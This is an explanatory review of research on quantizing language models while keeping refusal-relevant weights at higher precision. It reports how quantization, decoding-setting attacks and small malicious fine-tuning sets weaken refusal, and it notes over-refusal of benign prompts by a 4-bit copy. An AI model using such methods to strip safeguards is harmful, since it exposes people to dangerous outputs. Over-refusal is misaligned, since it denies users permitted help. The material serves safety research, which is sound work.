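# Keeping safety-critical weights at higher precision when quantizing language models

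## Quantization, refusal and the idea of protecting some weights

Hybrid-precision protection is a proposed method of compressing a large language model without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Quantization, the usual way to shrink such a model, stores its weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Hybrid-precision protection quantizes most of the weights but leaves the ones that seem to matter most for refusal at 16 bits.

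The practical reason for the proposal is that people often run a different model from the one its developer tested. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Kaya notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy tends to check that it is still capable, but users assume without evidence that it still refuses the same requests.

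### What a weight is and what it costs to store

A weight is one of the numbers that a model learns in training. Weights are stored in large matrices, and a layer computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products. The values passed between layers are called activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 26 GB for the weights alone, far more than the graphics processor (GPU) of an ordinary laptop can hold. At 4 bits the same weights need about 6.5 GB. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran a 13-billion-weight model on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory. Google says that loading Gemma 4 31B, one of its open models, takes 69.9 GB of memory at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 and 17.5 GB at 4, including a 20% allowance for overhead. A model that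 takes up more memory also generates text more slowly, because the processor has to read the weights again for each new piece of text.

### Rounding to the nearest step

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. The software divides the weights into groups of neighbours, commonly 32, 64 or 128 per group, and gives each group a scale s, the distance between two adjacent values that the format can represent. It stores each weight w as the whole number round(w/s). When the model runs, the software multiplies that number by s to approximate w.

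Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a symmetric version that uses fifteen of them, from −7 to 7, where s is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. Lin and colleagues divide by 8 instead. For example, if a group had only four weights, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, then s would be 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

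| Original weight w | w/s | Stored number | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The rounding error is the restored weight minus the original. Its size is at most half a step, which is 0.05 here, and Lin and colleagues put the average at about a quarter of a step. At 8 bits the stored numbers run from −127 to 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.0055, and every error in this group is below 0.0015.

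The step s depends on the largest weight in the group, so one outlier makes rounding coarser for all the others. If the first weight were 1.40 instead of 0.70, s would double to 0.20, and −0.31 would be rounded to −0.40. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale, which takes up space. Kaya's main format uses 4-bit weights in groups of 64 and stores a scale and an offset for each group, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the average is 5.0.

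How much an error in a weight matters depends on the input that the weight is multiplied by. If all four inputs to the weights in the table equal 1, the exact output is 0.47 and the restored weights give 0.50. If the fourth input is 10 instead, the exact output falls to 0.11, but the restored weights still give 0.50 because the fourth weight has become zero. Two widely used methods try to limit such errors. Both run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see what inputs its weights receive.

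GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix column by column and, after each step, adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error in the layer's output. Frantar and colleagues found that plain rounding worked well at 8 bits but lost accuracy below that. GPTQ reduced models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy, in about four hours on one GPU.

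AWQ is based on the observation that 0.1% to 1% of a model's weight channels (the weights that multiply one input) matter far more than the rest because their input activations are large. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which reduces the weights' relative error without giving them extra bits.

Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ are all forms of post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training instead. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trainer keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights but computes the model's outputs with rounded ones, so that training can compensate for the rounding error. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which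 would block updates to the weights, so the trainer calculates the updates as if the rounding had not happened.

Some developers now release 4-bit models made in this second way. Google announced such versions in *Gemma 4 QAT models* in June 2026, and the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 4-bit weights from quantization-aware training for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose developers round most of its weights starting at supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example replies. Such a model learns any later refusal behaviour with the rounding already in place. Hybrid-precision protection addresses the more common case, in which a model learns to refuse at 16 bits and somebody rounds its weights afterwards.

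### Refusal and how researchers measure it

A language model gets most of its knowledge and fluency from its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Developers add refusal later, in post-training, when they teach the model to follow instructions and reward the replies that people prefer. Some evidence suggests that the effect of this later training is shallow. Kaya, drawing on earlier work, notes that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, cites an experiment in which ten malicious training examples raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8%.

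Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, conclude that quantization is likely to compromise safety because it changes the weights more than a little fine-tuning does. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Malicious fine-tuning deliberately moves the weights towards compliance, whereas ordinary rounding moves them in no particular direction, so rounding may do less harm even when it changes the weights more.

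The usual checks on a compressed model would miss this damage because they measure general ability, through exam questions, helpfulness ratings or perplexity (how badly the model predicts a reference text; lower is better), and include no requests that the model should decline. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on medical tasks and found that Qwen2.5-7B held its accuracy on multiple-choice questions best, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% at 16 bits to 30.7% at 4 bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes more generally that retained quality is an unstable guide to refusal, and *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that instruction-following and refusal degrade independently.

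Refusal therefore needs its own measures. The most common is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. It depends on the requests, how they are put to the model, and the judge that decides which replies count as harmful. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 0.3% for the 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat under ordinary conditions. When they varied the settings that control how the same model picks its words, a known way to get around refusal, the ASR was between 18.2% and 29.8%. How safe a quantized copy looks depends on which of these figures it is compared with, so only comparisons within the same set-up are informative.

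Automatic judges also make mistakes, including when a model is badly broken. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct with a method that did not suit it and got only invalid or irrelevant replies. The judges still put its attack success rate at 100%. The team left this combination of model and method out of its later analysis.

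A low ASR is not enough either, because a model that refused every request would score zero. Kaya therefore also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which typically occurs when an innocent prompt contains alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The tests use the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set and 210 benign requests written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original but also refused more of the benign requests that resembled them, so it had become more reluctant to answer without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

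### The proposal and what it assumes

Al Hakim and colleagues develop the proposal most fully, in a method they call Critical Weight Protection. They run examples through the 16-bit model to calculate how sensitive its behaviour on safety data is to each weight, then subtract the weight's importance to general ability. They do the same for fairness, add the two scores and rank the weights by the total. They keep the highest-ranking share, k, at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits.

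This is a case of mixed precision, the use of different bit-widths within one model, which has a good record of preserving general ability. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When they kept the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits, perplexity was only 11.39. With 1% chosen at random, it was 24.23. So for predicting text, a small share of the weights matters most, and measuring activations is enough to find them.

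Whether the same holds for refusal is an open question, and the proposal depends on three assumptions about it.

The first assumption is that the relevant weights can be found. A score has to distinguish weights that matter specifically for refusal from those that matter for producing any sensible sentence, since a model also needs the latter to refuse. Al Hakim and colleagues therefore subtract general importance. The ranking still depends on the examples used to compute it, and a weight that matters for one type of harmful request may score low on another.

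The proposal also assumes that these weights are a small share of the model. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's capabilities are concentrated in a small fraction of its weights. But Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits in their main runs, and the smallest share they tried was 20%. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 gives an average of about 4.1 bits per weight before overheads. Keeping 60% at 16 bits raises the average to 11.2, which is more than storing every weight at 8 bits.

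Finally, protection works only if rounding the weights that the score selects harms refusal. Even a weight that is vital to refusal may barely change when rounded, like the 0.70 in the table above. A protected weight also multiplies inputs that earlier layers have computed with rounded weights. If those inputs are wrong, the protected weight passes the error on, and protecting the right weights would still fail to preserve refusal.

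### A young idea

Few people have tested the proposal. Chen and colleagues tested it in one comparison in a 2025 paper that was mainly about repairing models after quantization. Al Hakim and colleagues made it their central method in January 2026.

Le has suggested protecting such weights but has not tested the idea. The abstract of Le's short AAAI-26 paper describes a study of how hybrid-precision designs can preserve "safety neurons", the units inside a model that are tied to refusal, but the body gives the subject only one paragraph. There, Le proposes to identify these neurons, observe how quantization changes their activations and then try a quantization scheme that spares them, and calls this "a later-stage line of work". The paper's one experiment tests a different remedy. Le fine-tuned a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included harmful examples, which produced an ASR of 83.65%,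 and then corrected the small add-on matrices that hold the result of the fine-tuning. The correction reduced the ASR to 0.19% but did not change the quantized weights of the underlying model.

A more recent plan, described in an appendix to *Lost in Refusal* (November 2026), uses 8 bits for the three layers that rank highest in a "refusal circuit", the parts of the model that appear to produce refusals, and 2 bits for the six lowest-ranking layers. The appendix compares this plan with uniform 4-bit storage and with three plans that have the same number of layers at each precision but choose them at random. The comparison covers perplexity and general knowledge but not refusal, and the appendix states that "the safety hypothesis is untested". On the knowledge test, the plan based on the refusal circuit scored below two of the three random ones.

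## How refusal changes when every weight is quantized alike

Protecting weights takes extra memory, which is justified only if an unprotected copy refuses harmful requests noticeably less often than the original. The most alarming measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who quantized two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, to 8 and 4 bits. Some of the 4-bit copies of Llama fulfilled more than 80% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the 16-bit original, but most of that increase has little to do with rounding.

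### Damage from rounding and damage from fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared four quantization methods. AWQ only rounds the weights. The other three also train the model on text that the team calls a quantization-assisting dataset. AQLM replaces groups of weights with combinations of entries from learned tables, then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT, a form of quantization-aware training, updates all the weights. QLoRA keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices beside them.

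The team ran each of these three methods on ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat collection, on ten non-toxic examples that taught the model absolute obedience, and on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the ASR of the resulting 4-bit copies in per cent. The bottom row shows the effect of the same obedience and harmful examples on the 16-bit models, without quantization.

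| | Llama: benign | Llama: obedience | Llama: harmful | Gemma: benign | Gemma: obedience | Gemma: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM, 4-bit | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| 16-bit, fine-tuned only | – | 68.2 | 50.0 | – | 59.1 | 42.3 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the damage. Training the 16-bit Llama on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0.3% to 50.0%, and training it on a hundred raised it to 80.3%. A 4-bit AQLM copy trained on the same hundred examples had only a slightly higher ASR, at 81.9%. For Gemma, the AQLM copy's ASR was slightly lower than the 16-bit model's, at 66.0% against 70.0%.

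Even the remaining gap is hard to attribute to rounding. After training on ten harmful examples, the 4-bit QLoRA copy of Llama had an ASR 35 points above that of the 16-bit model. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller, the gap was still 33 points. The difference in training methods is a likelier cause than the number of bits.

Chen and colleagues give no 16-bit control for benign data, so their results can't show exactly how much of the loss in refusal came from fine-tuning and how much from quantization. Earlier work cited by Al Hakim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusal in unquantized models. The results at different bit-widths also suggest that fine-tuning contributed to the loss, since moving from 8 bits to 4 added less than two points to the attack success rate (ASR) of any of the three Llama copies trained on benign data. Bit-width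 had a larger effect below 4 bits. The ASR of the AQLM copy rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2, and that of the QLoRA copy rose from 42.3% to 67.3% and 82.0%.

Keeping some weights at 16 bits would not prevent this kind of damage, since training can change a 16-bit weight at least as easily as a 4-bit one. The case for keeping safety-critical weights at higher precision therefore has to be based on methods that only round weights, without training them.

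### The right baseline for AWQ

AWQ is such a method, and Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama under a decoding attack, which varies how the model picks each token. Temperature controls how often the model departs from the most probable token. Top-k limits the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

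The quantized model's attack success rate (ASR) of 42.4% was measured at top-p 0.7. The 16-bit model's ASR at the same setting was 25.1%, so the increase was 17.3 points. The paper compares the 42.4% with the original model's 0.3%, measured under ordinary conditions, and in one passage with 29.8%, measured at a temperature of 0.95.

| Decoding setting | Llama, 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Increase at 4 bits |
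|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 17.3 |

Every row shows a loss, though one far smaller than a jump from 0.3% to 42.4%. Gemma's attack success rate rose by 5.7 to 7.5 percentage points at 4 bits.

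For both models, the 8-bit copies were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, which is puzzling. An 8-bit step is about sixteen times finer than a 4-bit one, so if rounding caused the damage, most of it should disappear at 8 bits. Either even tiny changes to the weights weaken refusal, which other measurements contradict, or something besides rounding differed between the original and the AWQ copies. A separate comparison of bit-widths in the same paper gives the AWQ copy of Llama an ASR of 10.5% at 8 bits and 17.4% at 4. These figures show the expected difference, but the paper does not explain why they are so much lower than the earlier ones.

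### Small changes in English, larger ones in Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues tested newer models and did no fine-tuning. Before trying their own protection method, they quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with five standard methods. GPTQ and AWQ store the weights in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() use 8 bits for both weights and activations. FP8 and LLM.int8() are dynamic, meaning they compute the activation scales while the model runs, whereas SmoothQuant fixes them beforehand.

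Refusal in English changed little, except in the broken SmoothQuant copy of Gemma. No method changed the ASR of Llama or Qwen by more than 0.6 points on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should decline. Gemma's ASR rose somewhat more, from 5.4% at 16 bits to between 7.7% and 8.3% in the four working quantized copies.

The results were different in other languages. The MultiJail test puts the same 315 harmful prompts to a model in several languages, and a judge model sorts the replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

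| Model | Language | 16-bit | FP8 | LLM.int8() | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| | Korean | 50.9 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| | Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
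| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| | Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

GPTQ did the most harm and halved the share of safe replies Llama gave in Arabic. AWQ also lowered the share in every Korean and Arabic test, though by less. A plausible reason is that developers do most of their safety training in English, so refusal in other languages is weaker to begin with.

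The share of safe replies can fall without the model complying more often. In Korean, the 16-bit Llama already gave invalid replies to 58.1% of the prompts. GPTQ raised that share to 72.2% and lowered the share of unsafe replies from 26.3% to 20.5%. The quantized model had lost some of its Korean and become less useful to an attacker. The Korean results for Gemma and Qwen are more worrying, because GPTQ raised the share of unsafe replies from 40.8% to 46.6% for Gemma and from 10.5% to 13.7% for Qwen.

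The two dynamic 8-bit methods stayed close to the original model, losing at most 3.6 points in the table. This makes them a strong baseline for hybrid-precision protection, which can take up more space than 8-bit storage.

### The best method for one model can be the worst for another

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,067 English questions. They took the questions from an older collection, kept those that a model would probably decline on ethical grounds, and removed poor ones by hand. Human raters and a judge model decided whether each reply was safe, and they agreed on 92% of replies.

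The judge rated the 16-bit Llama's replies safe on 93.1% of the questions. Its 4-bit copies scored 93.3% with a method called QUIK, 89.5% with AWQ and 84.4% with QUIP#. Mistral scored 84.8% before quantization and 83.1% with AWQ, but QUIK gave it the lowest of its three 4-bit results, 76.4%.

QUIK is relevant to protecting safety-critical weights because it leaves the most salient parts of the weight matrices unquantized. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that this may have preserved some of Llama's safety, but it did not do the same for Mistral. QUIK selects these parts for their general importance, so the result provides little evidence about protecting weights chosen for their role in refusal.

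Human raters found 7.4% of replies from the 16-bit Llama unsafe, compared with 7.8% from the QUIK copy and 13.5% from a 2-bit QUIP# copy. Even the 2-bit copy was much safer than a version of Llama whose refusal had been deliberately removed, for which the figure was 37.0%.

### Retained quality does not certify retained refusal

General quality is easy to check in a compressed model, so developers may test safety only when quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tests this shortcut on 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It compares each copy with the model's 16-bit version or, if that isn't available, the most precise version that is. It measures quality by how coherent answers are and how closely they match reference texts, and it tests safety with prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

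The audit calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality is at most 2 points lower than the original's but its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its quality fell by 2.1 points. In the worst case, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points but raised its main quality score by more than 8, so the shortcut would have approved that copy without a safety test.

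No correction to the quality score would make it a reliable substitute for measuring safety. In all 36 of the audit's pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. Each correlation is based on only a few copies of one model, so the nine dangerous copies are stronger evidence.

Other studies also found that quantization can make a model less safe while barely reducing its ability. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ lowered Llama's score for following instructions only from 66.8% to 65.8%, but halved its safe replies in Arabic. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* that a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-13B kept nearly all its accuracy on exam questions but lost more than 10% on questions reworded to mislead it. They did not test refusal of harmful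 requests, so their result supports only the general point that a quantized model can stay accurate on ordinary questions while getting worse in other ways.

The wording of refusals may be a better warning sign than quality. Copies that refused less also tended to lose their stock opening phrases and begin their refusals in more varied ways. The audit combines four features of refusal wording into a score, which flagged all ten worrying copies and put 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. Measurements inside the models did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others. The score's weights and cut-offs come from the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on others.

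### AWQ and GPTQ against the llama.cpp formats

The dangerous copies were very unevenly spread across formats. Most of the formats in the audit come from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The digit in each format's name gives its nominal number of bits.

| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by the judge's count (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
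| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ are all nominally 4-bit formats, but refusal barely changed in the Q4_K_M copies and collapsed in some of the AWQ and GPTQ copies. If the comparison is sound, many people could avoid most of this loss by choosing a different format, without finding any safety-critical weights. However, the audit rejects one of the six Q4_K_M copies and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level to consider, subject to review.

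Rounding may not explain the whole gap. The audit ran the llama.cpp copies in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in others, and programs can differ in how they format a prompt before the model receives it. The 8-point gain in quality is also suspicious, because rounding does not normally improve a small model's answers that much. The largest losses were in the models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ, and neither 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B was a hidden danger. The Qwen result fits the small changes that Al Hakim and colleagues found in the same model in English.

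### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models do not explain everything, because two teams got different results for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ raised the ASR of Gemma-7B-Instruct by about 6 to 7 points under varied decoding. Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the decoding, generating replies under 49 settings and judging the worst reply to each of 300 requests. They measured an ASR of 8.7% for the AWQ copy, slightly below the original's 9.3%. The teams used different requests and judges, and any of these choices could have changed the result. Their results for LLM.int8() also differ. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 19.2%, whereas Al Hakim and colleagues found that the ASR stayed within one point of the original's for all three models under the 49 settings.

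How refusals are counted can matter more than the quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, depending on whether a judge model reads the replies or a program searches them for typical refusal phrases. Two capable judge models differ much less. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the audit's main judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten worrying copies kept their classification.

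Scores on multiple-choice safety tests can overstate or understate how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. On SafetyBench, one such test, Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% both before and after its refusal was removed. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ cut the same model's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7% but raised its ASR on Do-Not-Answer by only 0.6 points. A model can evidently recognise what is harmful without refusing it, and can still refuse after it has lost the ability to answer such questions.

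Chance also contributes to small changes. Al Hakim and colleagues ran MultiJail three times with different random seeds, and the 16-bit Llama's share of safe English replies had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. GPTQ lowered this share by 4.6 points, not much more than the standard deviation. In Korean, the standard deviation was 6.4 points and the loss was 8.4.

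## Scoring weights for their importance to refusal

Hybrid-precision protection depends on a score that ranks weights by their importance to refusal. Most such scores come from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights, or from studies of how refusal works inside a model. Neither purpose required knowing what happens when a weight moves by half a rounding step, so a score that works well for its original purpose can still lead to protecting the wrong weights.

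### SNIP: weight times gradient

The loss, −log p(reply | prompt), measures how improbable a given reply is under the model. It is close to zero for a reply that the model is almost certain to give. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes, and software can calculate it for every weight.

SNIP, a score from pruning research, multiplies each weight w by its gradient g and ignores the sign:

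SNIP(w) = average over examples of |w × g|

The product of a weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. For a weight of 0.70 with a gradient of 2, the estimate is 1.4. A weight may raise the loss on one prompt and lower it on another, so the score averages the absolute values of the products. Otherwise the two effects would cancel, and the weight would look unimportant.

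In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used SNIP to look for the weights behind refusal in two Llama-2 chat models. They gave the 7-billion-weight model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and calculated the loss on its refusals. One version of their data contained the whole refusal, and another contained only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry".

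They also tried Wanda, a pruning score that takes less compute because it needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of the inputs the weight receives while the model is replying. Wanda resembles the activation measure behind AWQ. In early experiments, it did slightly worse than SNIP.

Chen and colleagues used the SNIP formula for Q-resafe. They average the score over calibration data and by default treat the top 60% of weights as safety-critical. When they repair a quantized model by further training, they recalculate the ranking every 1,000 steps because training changes which weights are important. In their one test of protection without training, they scored the weights of the 16-bit model.

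They do not specify which replies they use to calculate the score, and the choice affects which weights score highly. An appendix lists Alpaca-cleaned, a public set of instructions and replies, as data that helps to identify safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues used the same set, after filtering out safety-related examples, to represent general ability. A SNIP score calculated on ordinary Alpaca replies would mostly be high for weights that matter for following instructions of any kind.

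Even when computed on refusals, SNIP gives high scores to some weights that also matter for general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%.

### Subtracting general importance

To separate safety from general ability, Wei and colleagues calculated SNIP scores twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Within each row of a weight matrix, they took the weights in the top q% for safety and excluded any also in the top p% for general ability. They tried values of p and q between 0.1 and 90.

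ActSVD applies a similar idea to ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each spread over the whole matrix, and a rank is one such pattern. ActSVD finds the patterns that account for most of a layer's output on safety data, then removes whatever they share with the patterns that matter for general ability. In principle, this separates safety from general ability more finely, but it doesn't produce a list of weights to keep at 16 bits, since every pattern involves every weight in the matrix.

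Al Hakim and colleagues subtract one score from another instead. Their safety score for a weight is

SafeScore(w) = average g² on safety data − β × average g² on general data

The squared gradient approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in each weight. Unlike SNIP, the formula does not multiply by the weight, so a small weight can score as highly as a large one. The factor β sets how much a weight's general importance lowers its score, and the main experiments use β = 1.

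The safety data come from AdvBench and the general data from Databricks Dolly, a set of instructions and answers in the same single-turn format. The fairness score uses sentences about stereotypes and Wikipedia text instead. Both scores use 128 examples from each dataset. The formula adds the safety and fairness scores without rescaling them, so a dataset with much larger gradients than the others will largely determine the ranking.

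The idea comes from a method for making medical image classifiers fairer, which quantizes the weights that favour the patient groups a classifier already serves well. Al Hakim and colleagues put general ability in the place of the well-served group. As a check, they reversed the fairness score, so that it protected weights important to general ability and unimportant to fairness. The resulting model did worse on fairness than an ordinary 4-bit AWQ copy. The ranking evidently matters, but the result is also strange, because the reversed method kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits while AWQ kept none, and smaller rounding errors should not make a model less fair on average. Al Hakim and colleagues did not run this check on refusal.

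Subtraction suits a researcher who wants to study refusal in isolation, but it is harder to justify for protecting refusal. If a weight matters greatly to both refusal and general ability, its two terms may cancel when β = 1. The method will then round the weight to 4 bits, even though the rounding error still affects refusal. AWQ and GPTQ may preserve general ability well at 4 bits without adequately protecting refusal, because they choose their rounding to preserve outputs on general text, and an error that is small there may be larger on a harmful prompt.

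### Which reply the safety score should use

Al Hakim and colleagues describe their safety loss only as a cross-entropy loss on AdvBench, so it is unclear whether the target replies are refusals or harmful answers. Wei and colleagues paired AdvBench instructions with refusals, while Chen and colleagues paired ten of them with harmful answers for their fine-tuning tests.

A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can only refuse, with probability p, or comply. Its refusal margin is m = log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when refusal is more likely. The gradient of the loss on the refusal has (1 − p) times the magnitude of the margin's gradient, and the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer has p times that magnitude.

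If the model refuses with a probability of 99%, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. Squaring them makes the safety term almost 10,000 times smaller with refusals as targets than with harmful answers. The general term stays the same, so it would far outweigh the safety term, and the top-ranked weights would mainly be those that matter least to general ability. SNIP on its own is less affected, because multiplying every weight's score by the same factor does not change their order.

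Using refusals as targets would also give more weight to prompts that the model refuses less reliably. A prompt it refuses 60% of the time would count 1,600 times as much in the average as one it refuses 99% of the time, if the margin were equally sensitive on both. This could be an advantage, since rounding is most likely to change the reply to a borderline prompt. Using harmful answers as targets keeps the safety term large, but a long answer also raises the scores of weights that the model needs to write about the answer's subject. The exact factors will differ in practice because real replies contain many tokens and real models have more than two options. The general effect should remain, because a model that refuses reliably has little loss on its own refusals.

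### Scoring whole neurons

Several teams score neurons instead of single weights, but papers define "neuron" differently. Wei and colleagues use the term for one entry of a weight matrix. In SN-Tune, a method that trains only the neurons tied to safety, it means a whole row or column of thousands of entries.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, find the neurons for SN-Tune from harmful requests alone, with no replies. For a request x, the importance of a neuron N is

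importance(N, x) = ‖h without N − h‖

where h is the layer's output and the double bars measure the size of the difference. A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold for every harmful request in the set. This avoids the choice of target reply, and the team found a way to calculate all neurons in a layer at once instead of one by one.

The formula measures how much a neuron changes its layer's output, but a neuron can change that output a great deal without affecting whether the model refuses. Using only harmful requests also can't rule out neurons that are active for every request. Such neurons don't seem to dominate the set selected in Llama-2-7B-Chat, since removing the set lowered the model's average score on two general tests only from 36.5 to 34.8. Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on Wikipedia text to find what they call foundation neurons.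 Some of these are also safety neurons, and a later version of their method excludes them from the safety set.

Contrastive Neuron Attribution compares two sets of prompts. It covers only the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, and leaves out the attention part, which moves information between tokens. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and calculate

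difference(N) = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They then select the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, excluding any that are among the most active for at least 80% of varied prompts. The calculation needs no gradients, and 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts were enough for their main test.

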